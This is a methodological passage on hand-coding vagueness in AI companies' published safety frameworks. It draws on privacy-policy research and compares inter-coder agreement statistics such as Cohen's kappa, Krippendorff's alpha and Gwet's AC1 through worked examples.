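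The last code covers what a developer commits to do when a test or threshold produces a bad result. The commitment is precise if a reader with full records could tell whether the developer kept it. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the required safety procedures. In the corresponding passage of version 2.0, Anthropic says it will "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it cannot immediately implement the required safeguards. The verb is still "will," so the passage stays at the same level on the ladder, but the action is much harder to check because "promptly" is vague about timing and "acceptable" is vague about the result.

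A passage can name a specific action but leave its extent vague. In version 3.0, Anthropic says that under certain conditions it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed." Delay is a recognizable action, but a delay of one day might satisfy the sentence, so coders should mark the type of action as precise and its extent as vague. A passage can also become weaker and vaguer at the same time. Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models weakens the consequence and also makes it vaguer, since it now depends on whether mitigations are "sufficient." A codebook that records only whether the passage became weaker would miss the added vagueness.

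### Coding three real passages

Three of the passages that Zhu uses to guide coders show how the dimensions work together. They are one from Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research, the sentence about updating safety cases, and one in which three named councils became an "appropriate governance function." Together they contain at least seven separate edits.

| Earlier wording | Later wording | Dimension | Effect |
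|---|---|---|---|
| "(e.g. 2x)" | deleted | Threshold | More vague |
| "2020-2024 rates" | "historical rates" | Threshold | Detail omitted |
| "Can or has been used" | "Has been used" | Threshold | Narrower, no vaguer |
| "will be updated" | "may be updated" | Obligation | More discretion |
| "through red-teaming" | deleted | Scope | Detail omitted |
| no condition | "if deemed necessary" | Trigger | More discretion |
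| Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | Actor | Detail omitted, some vagueness |

The old research threshold applied to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates." "Substantially" is vague, but the example made clear that a doubling counted. The new version still uses "substantially" but drops the example, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether a doubling counts. The old wording was also imprecise, because it gave no way to measure AI progress and left unclear whether a 50 percent increase would count. A coder may therefore want an intermediate code for thresholds that have an example but no measure.

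Under Zhu's list rule, "e.g." introduces an illustration, and changing an illustration is immaterial unless it alters the rule. Yet Zhu codes the deletion of "2x" as a weakening because it removed a quantitative anchor. This decision is defensible because "2x" was the only indication of how much acceleration the threshold required, so removing it changed which cases were clear. By contrast, if a developer deletes one example from a list of risks, the general term may still cover it. The codebook would be more consistent if it said that an example counts as part of a threshold when it supplies the threshold's only number.

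Before the third edit in the table, a model could reach the threshold if people *could* use it to accelerate research to that degree. Now someone must actually have done so. This arguably makes the text clearer, because past use is easier to establish than what a model could do. It also makes the threshold less protective, because it takes effect later. Coding the passage as a whole would hide the fact that the edit had both effects.

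The safety-case sentence moved mainly from obligation to discretion. "Will be updated" is on the first rung of the ladder and "may be updated" is on the third. "If deemed necessary" is also better understood as discretion than as vagueness. Readers could disagree about whether an update was necessary if the condition were only "if necessary." By adding "deemed," Google DeepMind made the condition depend on somebody's judgment, and a reader with full records could check whether anyone had made that judgment. The phrase omits who decides, so the actor needs a code of its own.

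The passage about councils mainly loses information about who acts. A reader with internal records could probably find out which body had reviewed a decision, but would struggle to show that it was the wrong one, because the new text doesn't say what makes a body "appropriate." That word is vague in the strict sense. If the new text had said only "a governance function," the change would have been a pure omission.

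### Hand coding in privacy research

The closest precedent for this coding is research on privacy policies. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the content of 15 policies and derives a taxonomy of vague terms. According to Kotal and colleagues, the policies came from three sectors. *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Fella and Liao, 2018) reproduces the resulting list of 40 terms, which experts identified by hand and sorted into four categories. A companion paper to the 2016 study, *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, led by Joel Reidenberg, applies the same approach to ambiguity and regulation.

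| Category | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 9 | as needed, appropriate, necessary, from time to time |
| Generalization | 12 | generally, typically, primarily, among other things |
| Modality | 8 | may, might, could, possibly |
| Numeric quantifier | 11 | some, certain, most, various |

Bhatia and colleagues then tested the taxonomy by asking readers to compare pairs of statements. They used the answers to rank the terms by vagueness, both alone and in combination, such as "may" and "as needed" in the same sentence. Their theory predicts how adding a second vague term raises or lowers the vagueness of the whole statement. In further surveys, people became less willing to share personal information as the statements became vaguer, which suggests that ordinary readers notice these differences and that the categories reflect more than the researchers' own taste.

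The list doesn't transfer well to safety frameworks. It contains "appropriate," "necessary" and "may," but not "severe," "acceptable," "substantially" or "promptly," which account for much of the vagueness in the passages above. The old wording of the Google DeepMind threshold contains one listed term ("can"), and the new wording contains none, so a coder who counted terms would conclude that the threshold became less vague when Google DeepMind removed the number and the dates. The list would, however, catch "may be updated if deemed necessary," which has two listed terms.

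A fixed list can also flag too much. When Liu and colleagues applied the 40 terms to 1,010 privacy policies, they found at least one in 38 percent of sentences. Some of those sentences may be checkable, since the list includes "everyone," a general word that often has a clear meaning. Liu and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a comprehensive list. For a few dozen frameworks, a list is still useful for prompting coders to look twice at a phrase, as long as they use the codebook to decide whether it is vague.

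In a later study, *Semantic Incompleteness in Privacy Policy Goals*, Bhatia and Breaux (2018) hand-coded five retailers' privacy policies, treating omissions separately from vague wording. They divided the text into statements, identified each action on personal data (collecting, retaining, using or transferring it), and marked the phrases that answered questions such as who acts, why, and under what condition. They found 281 actions in 202 statements, and 17 types of detail about those actions. About eight of the 102 conditions were vague, such as "as necessary," while at least 179 of the 281 actions had no condition.

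The comparison has limits. Not every action needs a condition, and Bhatia and Breaux looked at each statement alone, so they would have counted a detail as missing even if the next sentence supplied it. But the comparison suggests that researchers who search only for vague words may overlook a much larger number of omissions. The same could easily be true of safety frameworks, and researchers can find out by asking the same questions of every commitment.

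Their surveys also suggest that readers' comfort may be a poor measure of clarity. Adding a purpose ("to provide you services") to a bare statement made people more willing to share their information, but adding a source ("from you") made them less willing, even though both additions make the statement more complete. If researchers asked readers how reassuring a safety framework was, a precise account of an alarming risk might score worse than a vague one.

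Legal duties to disclose have not removed vagueness from privacy policies. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting the Fog*, studied 95 popular websites a year after California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect. Many companies stated that they did not "sell" personal information, while others with apparently similar practices acknowledged that their sharing might legally count as a sale. A survey of 364 Californians showed that this inconsistency made the policies harder to understand. In Europe, *Strategic indeterminacy and online privacy policies*, an analysis of 350 policies, argues that many companies still use strategic vagueness about why they process data, although EU law requires clear and plain language. These findings imply that a statutory term can be just as vague as a company's own, so anyone coding safety frameworks under SB 53 should not mark a phrase as precise merely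 because it comes from a law.

### Asking which passage is vaguer

When coders give passages absolute ratings, one may give a three where another gives a four, and the same coder may become stricter over an afternoon. Even good definitions don't fully remove this inconsistency. Paired comparison avoids it by giving coders the easier task of choosing the vaguer of two passages. People can often do this even when they have no idea what score either passage deserves.

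The Bradley–Terry model, which Bhatia and colleagues used, turns many such choices into a scale. It gives each passage a score and assumes that the probability of a reader judging passage A vaguer than passage B depends only on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

P(A is judged vaguer than B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If passages A and B have equal scores, the probability that a reader chooses A is 50 percent. If A's score is 1.1 higher, the probability is about 75 percent, and if it is 2.2 higher, about 90 percent. A computer finds the scores that make the readers' choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so the analyst sets one passage's score to zero and measures the others relative to it.

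Under the model, readers who choose A over B 75 percent of the time and B over C 75 percent of the time should choose A over C about 90 percent of the time. Researchers can check this prediction. A result far from 90 percent suggests that readers are using different standards for different pairs, perhaps judging thresholds in one and verbs in another. In that case, a single scale of vagueness is probably a mistake.

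The main drawback is the number of comparisons. With *n* texts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so twelve current frameworks make 66 pairs and all 43 texts in Zhu's corpus make 903. At five minutes per pair, one reader would need five and a half hours for the first set and 75 hours for the second. Five minutes is only enough for short passages, and nobody can hold two complete frameworks in mind and judge which is vaguer. It is better to compare what each developer has written about one subject, such as the conditions for halting deployment.

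Readers don't have to compare every pair. If each of the 43 texts appeared in ten comparisons, the total would fall to 215, though the scores would be less certain. The pairs must still link all the texts, because the model cannot place two groups on one scale if no reader has compared a text from one with a text from the other.

Small studies run into another problem when every reader judges one passage vaguer than everything they compare it with. Their choices then set no upper limit on the passage's score, so the calculation has no finite answer. Analysts can add a correction that pulls extreme scores toward the middle. However, the size of the passage's lead will depend partly on that correction, so it is safer to report only that the passage came first.

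A paired comparison also cannot show whether the best passage is good enough. All twelve developers could write very vague conditions for halting deployment, and one would still rank as the least vague. Researchers can partly fix this by including some invented passages of known quality. If a sentence with a named test, a number and a deadline ranks as far less vague than every real passage, readers can see how much room the developers have to improve.

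The ranking also doesn't show why readers found one passage vaguer than another. They may choose a passage because it is longer or has more jargon, without realizing it. Narrow codes and paired comparisons therefore work well together. The codes identify particular faults, and the comparisons test whether readers find passages with more of those faults vaguer. The current frameworks make only 66 pairs, so a small team can do this check on at least one important subject.

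### Piloting and freezing the codebook

Researchers try out a codebook on some texts and revise it before the main coding, because no one can foresee every odd sentence. Chen and colleagues first did an exploratory reading of the privacy policies in their study, then listed patterns for each type of disclosure and applied the list in two further rounds of coding. An exploratory reading lets researchers discover distinctions they hadn't thought of, which they can then apply to every document in the later rounds.

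Researchers have to freeze the codebook at some point, which means saving a dated version and using it for all the final codes. If they discover a serious problem afterward, they can issue a new version, but they then need to recode every unit that the change could affect. Otherwise they will have coded the first and last documents under different rules, and an apparent difference between developers may come only from the change in the codebook.

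Zhu's first pass through all 710 rows, using version 0.1 of the codebook, served partly as a pilot. It raised six questions, including how to treat present-tense statements and changes that go in both directions. Zhu answered them in version 0.2, froze that version the next day, and individually reviewed every row the clarifications affected. After further disagreements, Zhu settled on four interpretations of the existing rules and then re-examined 249 disputed rows.

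With so few documents, it is hard to avoid basing the rules on the cases being coded, but the researcher risks fitting the rules too closely to those cases. One of the six clarifications concerns a single revision by xAI and specifies how to code two particular sentences. That ruling will not help anyone code a new framework. Such rulings are sometimes unavoidable, but the researcher should list them separately from the general rules and explain the reasoning.

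Texts just outside the corpus make good material for a pilot. IBM's summary of its governance practices and Samsung's framework for on-device AI contain similar language, so coders could pilot on them without using any of the main frameworks. If the pilot has to use a framework from the corpus, coders should code it again from scratch after the freeze, preferably without seeing their earlier codes. The sample that tests agreement should also exclude any passage used as a worked example in the codebook, because coders who have read the answer will agree on it.

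## Measuring agreement between coders

Once two coders have applied the frozen codebook to the same commitments, the researcher can check how often their codes match. If the codes often differ, a ranking of developers depends partly on who did the coding. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistics for measuring agreement, and the choice of statistic can affect the reported agreement more than the coders' performance does.

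Suppose two coders independently mark each of 40 commitments as "vague" or "precise," and they agree on 34. Their measured agreement can be as high as 0.85 or as low as 0.17, depending on the statistic used and how many commitments they mark as vague.

### Percent agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the share of units to which both coders gave the same code, here 34/40 = 0.85. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that the coders would have reached by luck. The main alternatives are Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1, which all correct for luck in the same way:

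coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the coders' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

Chance agreement cannot be observed directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that it depends on a model of how coders would assign codes if nothing about the units made them agree. The four coefficients use different models.

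### Four models of chance

In the first version of the example, the coders use the two codes equally often.

| Balanced set | Coder 2: vague | Coder 2: precise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: vague | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Coder 1: precise | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Scott's pi (1955) pools both coders' codes. Here 40 of the 80 codes are "vague," so the pooled share *p* is 0.5. Pi models chance agreement as two random draws from this pool, which match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so pi is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

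Cohen's kappa, from 1960, calculates chance agreement from each coder's own share of "vague" codes, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Coders assigning codes at random in those proportions would be expected to agree on *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) of the items. Both shares are 0.5 in the balanced set, so chance agreement is again 0.50 and kappa is also 0.70.

Pi and kappa differ when one coder is stricter than the other. Suppose that in all six disagreements coder 1 chose "vague" and coder 2 chose "precise." Coder 1 would have marked 23 commitments as vague and coder 2 only 17. The pooled share of "vague" codes is still half, so pi remains 0.70. Chance agreement for kappa falls to 0.489, which raises kappa slightly, to 0.71. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this increase a serious defect. A consistent difference between coders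 is evidence that they are applying the codebook differently, and it should not improve the score.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is 6/40 = 0.15. Expected disagreement is the probability that two codes drawn from the pool of 80 differ, without putting the first one back. For the balanced set this is 2 × 40 × 40 / (80 × 79) = 0.506, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.506 = 0.70. With two coders and unordered categories, alpha is nearly the same as pi. Drawing without replacement makes alpha slightly higher in small samples (here 0.704, compared with 0.700 for pi).

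Gwet's AC1 makes a different assumption about how coders work. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that a coder knows the right code for some units and picks one of the two codes at random, with equal probability, for the others. Coders can then agree by chance only on units where at least one of them guessed, and on those units they match half the time. The share of such units is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when the codes split evenly, as they would if everyone guessed, and 0 when all the codes are the same. The chance agreement for AC1 is half of that, or 2*p*(1 − *p*). In the balanced set, chance agreement is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and AC1 is 0.70.

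### When most commitments are vague

The four coefficients agree so closely only because the codes are evenly split. Codes for safety frameworks will often be uneven. If one vague detail is enough to make a commitment count as vague, most commitments will. Narrow codes can be just as uneven, since few commitments contain a numerical threshold or name a decision-maker.

In the second version of the example, the coders still agree on 34 commitments, but 33 of those are vague.

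| Skewed set | Coder 2: vague | Coder 2: precise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: vague | 33 | 3 | 36 |
| Coder 1: precise | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

Percent agreement is still 0.85. Each coder now marks 90 percent of the commitments as vague, so chance agreement for both pi and kappa is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Both coefficients are (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03/0.18 = 0.17. For alpha, the pooled codes are 72 "vague" and 8 "precise". Expected disagreement is 2 × 72 × 8 / (80 × 79) = 0.182, and alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.182 = 0.18. For AC1, chance agreement falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the coefficient is (0.85 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.82.

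| Statistic | Chance agreement, balanced | Result, balanced | Chance agreement, skewed | Result, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | none | 0.85 | none | 0.85 |
| Scott's pi | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Two coders who each assigned "vague" at random to 90 percent of the 40 commitments would agree on about 32.8 of them. In the skewed result, the real coders agreed on 34, only 1.2 more than chance out of a possible 7.2. They agreed on only one of the seven commitments that either of them coded "precise."

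Kappa and alpha are also unstable in this situation. If coder 2 changed a single code, so that the coders agreed on two precise commitments instead of one, kappa would rise from 0.17 to 0.38. The same change in the balanced set would raise kappa from 0.70 to 0.75.

When one coder gives every item the same code and the other doesn't, kappa is zero however often they agree. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) scored AI models for analyzing satellite and map data against a rubric. In its small calibration sample, two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models on one attribute, and kappa was 0.00. The study also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which they agreed on all 14. Kappa is strictly undefined there, because perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 if the codes vary at all and zero divided by zero if they don't. *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which two language models labeled research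 papers, correctly reports kappa as undefined for a group of papers that all had the same label.

### The dispute over skewed codes

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. First, coders can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa, as in the skewed set. Second, coders who lean in opposite directions can get a higher kappa than coders who lean the same way. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, illustrates the second paradox with two pairs of raters who each agree on 60 of 100 cases. In one pair, the raters call 60 and 70 cases positive, and kappa is 0.13. In the other, they call 60 and 30 positive, and kappa is 0.26, although they differ much more in how often they call a case positive.

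Gwet's case for AC1 depends on holding the coders' skill constant. Suppose each coder classifies 90 percent of cases correctly, whichever category they belong to, and the coders' errors are independent. They will then agree on 82 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), whether the trait being coded is common or rare. When half the cases have the trait, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64. When 90 percent have it, kappa falls to 0.39 and AC1 rises to 0.74. At 99 percent, kappa is 0.07 and AC1 is 0.78. Because the coders are equally good throughout, Gwet regards the fall in kappa as a fault in the statistic.

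Krippendorff rejects the idea that this is a paradox. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), he explains that alpha is zero when observers cannot distinguish among the units. If nearly every unit receives the same code, the data contain very little evidence that the coders can distinguish them. Two broken thermometers stuck at 37 degrees would agree on every patient without being reliable. On this view, a low alpha in the skewed set means that these 40 commitments provide too little evidence to tell whether the coders are reliable. Krippendorff has also proposed reporting how much information the data carry about reliability, much as researchers report the power of a statistical test.

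Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, criticize AC1 more directly. They point out that 2*p*(1 − *p*), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is also the probability that two independent coders would *disagree* if each chose "vague" with probability *p*. As the codes become more lopsided, agreement by luck becomes more likely, but AC1 subtracts less for it.

In the skewed set, AC1 can be high even when coders guess. Two coders who marked 90 percent of commitments as vague at random, without reading the text, would have an expected AC1 of 0.78, barely below the real coders' 0.82. If each coder marked four commitments as precise and they never chose the same one, they would agree on 32 of 40, the lowest agreement possible with those totals. AC1 would still be 0.76, while kappa would be −0.11. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*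 (2025), a study of software that detects seizures in newborns, found in a simulation that AC1 stopped responding to the amount of disagreement once one category was more than ten times as common as the other. The skewed set, at nine to one, is close to that point.

Gwet's example with equally skilled coders is still a serious argument, but it leaves out how coding errors affect the rare category. Take 100 commitments, of which 50 are vague and 50 precise, and a coder who is right 90 percent of the time. The coder will call 50 of them precise, and 45 of those will be precise. Now suppose that 90 are vague and 10 precise. The same coder will call nine of the precise commitments precise, but also nine of the vague ones, so half of the "precise" codes will be wrong. The coder will also report that 82 percent of the commitments are vague when the true figure is 90. The coder's skill hasn't changed,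 but the codes are less useful, and the fall in kappa reflects this. For a study that aims to find the few developers who make precise commitments, Krippendorff's position is stronger.

### An experiment with known answers

Most of this dispute rests on algebra and invented tables. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested the statistics on real people doing a task with known answers. More than 300 raters in 53 cities judged online which of several bars was the longest. The researchers varied the number of answer categories (two, four, six or eight), the difficulty of the comparison (eight levels) and how unevenly the correct answers were distributed (three levels). They assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of ratings.

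Zhao and colleagues designed the bars so that anyone who guessed would almost always be choosing between the longest and the second longest. Two people guessing this way match on the wrong bar as often as on the right one, so they estimated chance agreement as twice the number of matching wrong answers. They defined true reliability as the observed agreement minus this estimate, and checked how well each statistic tracked it.

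| Statistic | Variation in true reliability explained | Average, even split | Average, 99-to-1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 72% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Scott's pi | 31% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Cohen's kappa | 31% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 31% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Zhao and colleagues tested measures of agreement on coders who had to tell bars apart. Percent agreement, which textbooks warn against, predicted true reliability best, though it was 13 points too high on average. Pi, kappa and alpha behaved almost identically and predicted it worst. They put chance agreement at about 57 percent on average, but the observed figure was 13 percent. True reliability depended mainly on how hard the bars were to tell apart, which none of the coefficients takes into account when estimating chance agreement. Zhao and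 colleagues conclude that these formulas assume coders guess as much as possible, while real coders guess reluctantly and mostly on hard cases.

This is good evidence that a low kappa on skewed data doesn't necessarily mean the coding was careless. It is weaker evidence for going back to percent agreement, which did well partly because true reliability was defined as percent agreement minus a fairly small amount. That definition also gives a match on the common answer the same weight as a match on the rare one, and whether they should have the same weight is the point in dispute.

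The task also differed from coding safety frameworks in that the raters had no way to know or guess how the answers were distributed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people do have expectations about the distribution in other tasks, and call for further experiments on them. Someone who has just coded 30 commitments as vague will expect the next one to be vague too, and may code doubtful cases as vague. Two coders who do this would often agree without having read carefully, and the problem would not be visible in percent agreement. The raters' answers could also be checked against the actual lengths of the bars, but there is nothing outside the codebook to check a borderline commitment against.

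### Graded scales

Many codebooks use ordered categories, such as the four-level scale of obligation. Ordinary kappa and alpha treat every disagreement alike, so a disagreement between "will" and "intend to" counts as much as one between "will" and "recommend." Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, and the ordinal version of alpha give more weight to disagreements between categories that are further apart.

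For example, two coders grade 30 commitments as checkable, partly checkable or uncheckable. Each uses every grade ten times, and they disagree on eight commitments. Ordinary kappa is 0.60 wherever the disagreements fall. For weighted kappa, the researcher gives each disagreement a weight, and then computes:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

With linear weights, a disagreement of one grade counts as 1 and a disagreement of two grades counts as 2. If all eight disagreements are one grade apart, the average observed disagreement is 8 × 1/30 = 0.267. If coders choose at random, four of the nine equally likely combinations are one grade apart and two are two grades apart, so the average expected disagreement is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2)/9 = 0.889. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 0.267/0.889 = 0.70. If all eight disagreements are two grades apart, the observed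 average doubles and kappa is 0.40. Quadratic weights, which count a two-grade disagreement as 4, widen the gap between the two kappas.

| Statistic | Disagreements one grade apart | Disagreements two grades apart |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Ordinal alpha bases the distance between two grades on how often coders used each grade, so it doesn't assume that the grades are equally far apart. The distance is the number of codes in the grades between the two, plus half the codes in each of the two, and alpha weights a disagreement by the square of that distance. If coders hardly ever use the middle grade, the top and bottom grades count as closer together.

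Treating ordered categories as unordered can lower alpha substantially. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, but treating the four points as unordered categories gave 0.48, because most disagreements were only one point apart.

A researcher should choose the weights before seeing the codes, since switching from linear to quadratic weights raised weighted kappa in the example from 0.70 to 0.80. Weighted kappa can also be high even when coders repeatedly disagree about which of the top two grades to assign. This matters if the study reports the share of commitments that are fully checkable, because that share depends on how coders separate those two grades. The researcher should then also report agreement on the top grade alone,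 with all lower grades merged.

Weighting kappa doesn't solve the problem of skew either. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, weighted kappa varied widely and sometimes fell below zero on scales where most items received the same grade.

### Several coders and missing codes

Cohen's kappa compares two coders. With three or more, researchers can average kappa over every pair or use Fleiss's K, which extends Scott's pi to larger groups. AC1 also has a version for several coders. Alpha works for any number of coders without modification and allows for units that some coders have not coded, which are common when a small team divides up long documents. These missing codes are different from the code "omitted," which is a finding about the text.

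Alpha is calculated from the pairs of codes within each unit. Suppose three coders mark one commitment as vague, vague and precise. Counting each pair in both directions gives six pairs, of which two match and four don't. Each pair has a weight of 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of codes the commitment received, so the weight here is 1/2. The commitment contributes one match and two mismatches, or three entries for its three codes. With only two codes, it would contribute two entries. A commitment that only one person coded has no pairs and is excluded.

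Krippendorff works through a case with four observers, 12 units and 7 of the 48 codes missing. One unit has only one code, so 40 usable codes remain. Alpha is 0.74 if the categories are treated as unordered and 0.82 if they are treated as ranks.

Researchers using Fleiss's K have to discard every unit with a missing code. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared K with Krippendorff's alpha in simulations. With complete data, the two coefficients were practically identical. When the researchers deleted half the codes at random, alpha remained stable, while K was off by more than 20 percent.

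Gaps in the coding must be random. If coders skip commitments that are hard to classify, they remove the cases on which they would have disagreed most, and alpha comes out too high. The codebook should therefore require a code for every assigned unit, with a "cannot decide" category if needed, so that gaps come only from how the team divided the work.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Two widely used limits for judging whether alpha is high enough come from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, first published in 1980. Researchers can rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.800 and draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.800. By this standard, the balanced set, with 85 percent agreement, supports only tentative conclusions.

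Landis and Koch proposed verbal labels for kappa in 1977, and many studies still use them. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents them alongside a slightly different version that Altman published in 1991.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | no label |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Up to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| Up to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Up to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
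| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Very good |

A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" in Landis and Koch's scheme, but a similar alpha falls below Krippendorff's lower limit. According to a review that Lombard and colleagues cite, a coefficient of 0.90 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.80 in most situations, but experts disagree widely about lower values. Researchers often accept 0.70 for exploratory work.

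None of these thresholds is based on a calculation of how much error a study can tolerate. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, call such thresholds arbitrary rules of thumb. They tried to replace them by simulating 4,900 evaluators with known amounts of error, which showed how agreement corresponds to error in a particular task. Gwet's figures can be used for a rough version of the same check. Two coders who are each right about nine commitments in ten would have a kappa of 0.64 on a set in which half the commitments are vague, just under the 0.667 threshold, and 0.39 on a set in which 90 percent are vague. Zapf and colleagues also warn against general cut-offs, because the coefficients depend strongly on how common each category is.

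The labels are especially misleading for AC1. In the skewed set, the same 40 pairs of codes count as "slight" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, because the labels were meant for kappa and AC1 usually gives higher values. Otherwise, a researcher could turn a failing result into an excellent one by switching from kappa to AC1.

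It is sensible to choose a cut-off in advance and say what will happen to codes that miss it. A researcher might drop them, merge categories, or report them only as tentative. The cut-off should depend on what the codes are for. A code used to rank one developer above another needs better agreement than one that only helps the researcher find passages to reread.

### What to report

Each variable needs its own coefficient. If coders have an alpha of 0.95 on the strength of obligation and 0.45 on triggers, the average of 0.70 looks tolerable, but the findings about triggers are nearly worthless. Lombard and colleagues cite a review of 128 articles in consumer research, of which 36 percent reported only an overall figure. The coefficient should also be calculated from the codes the coders assigned independently, before they discussed their disagreements, because adjudication removes the disagreement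 that the coefficient is meant to measure.

Along with the coefficient, the researcher should report the raw agreement, how often each coder used each category, and the number of units. For a code with two categories, the simplest way to do this is to print the full two-by-two table. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer, see whether a low value comes from skew or from frequent disagreement, and work out the agreement for each category. In the skewed set, the other coder agreed with 66 of the 72 "vague" codes (92 percent) but only 2 of the 8 "precise" codes (25 percent).

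Alpha is the best default for small sets of frameworks because it handles graded scales, several coders and missing codes. AC1 is a reasonable addition but should not be reported alone. For this reason, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together. Its annotators judged the vast majority of items correct, which pushed kappa toward zero. With only a few dozen units, one changed code can move alpha substantially, so a confidence interval is also necessary.

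If raw agreement is high and alpha is low, the researcher can collect better evidence instead of switching to a coefficient that gives a higher value. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend testing reliability on a random sample of the material. If nearly all of that sample is vague, the coders can also code a second set, chosen to include more commitments that look precise, such as those with numbers, dates or named committees. A high alpha on the second set would show that the coders can tell vague commitments from precise ones. It would not estimate alpha for the whole corpus, so the two results belong in separate rows. A low alpha on both sets would suggest that the definition of "precise" needs revising.

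## Drawing conclusions from a few dozen documents

Suppose a researcher codes all twelve current frameworks and finds that nine (75 percent) use vague conditions for halting deployment. Statisticians normally give such a figure a margin of error because it would vary from sample to sample, but here there is no other sample. Whether the 75 percent still needs a margin of error depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from it.

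### When the data are all there is

Berk, Western and Weiss (1995), in *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations*, use the term "apparent population" for a complete set of units to which nobody could add, even in principle. Western and Jackman (1994), in *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, cite an early version of that paper for the argument that researchers who drop statistical inference because their data include every country imply that history could have turned out only one way. Western and Jackman suggest asking whether the same historical conditions, set in motion again, would produce identical data. Anyone who answers no is uncertain about the process, even if the data include every case.

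A different lawyer or a tighter deadline could surely have changed a "will" to a "may" in a safety framework, and the count of nine could have been eight or ten. Zhu takes this view, treating the corpus as a census but reporting intervals to describe the process that produced the revisions.

*Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* (Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers with data on a whole population have nothing left to infer. When researchers sample *n* of a population's *N* units, they can multiply the standard error by the square root of 1 − *n*/*N*. This reduces the error by 29 percent if they have sampled half the population, and to zero if they have sampled all of it. To get a standard error above zero from a census, they have to imagine an infinite "superpopulation" from which the real units were drawn at random. Berk himself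 later attacked this approach in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001), which calls such populations circular because researchers define them only as whatever the data could be a random sample of. It concludes that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary."

Western and Jackman also dislike superpopulations. A conventional 95 percent interval describes how often such intervals would contain the truth over many repetitions, but nobody can repeat history. They propose Bayesian statistics instead, which treats probability as a researcher's degree of belief and combines prior knowledge with the data. Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, replies that this doesn't remove the problem, because someone with complete data can only be uncertain about something beyond the data, whichever kind of statistics they use.

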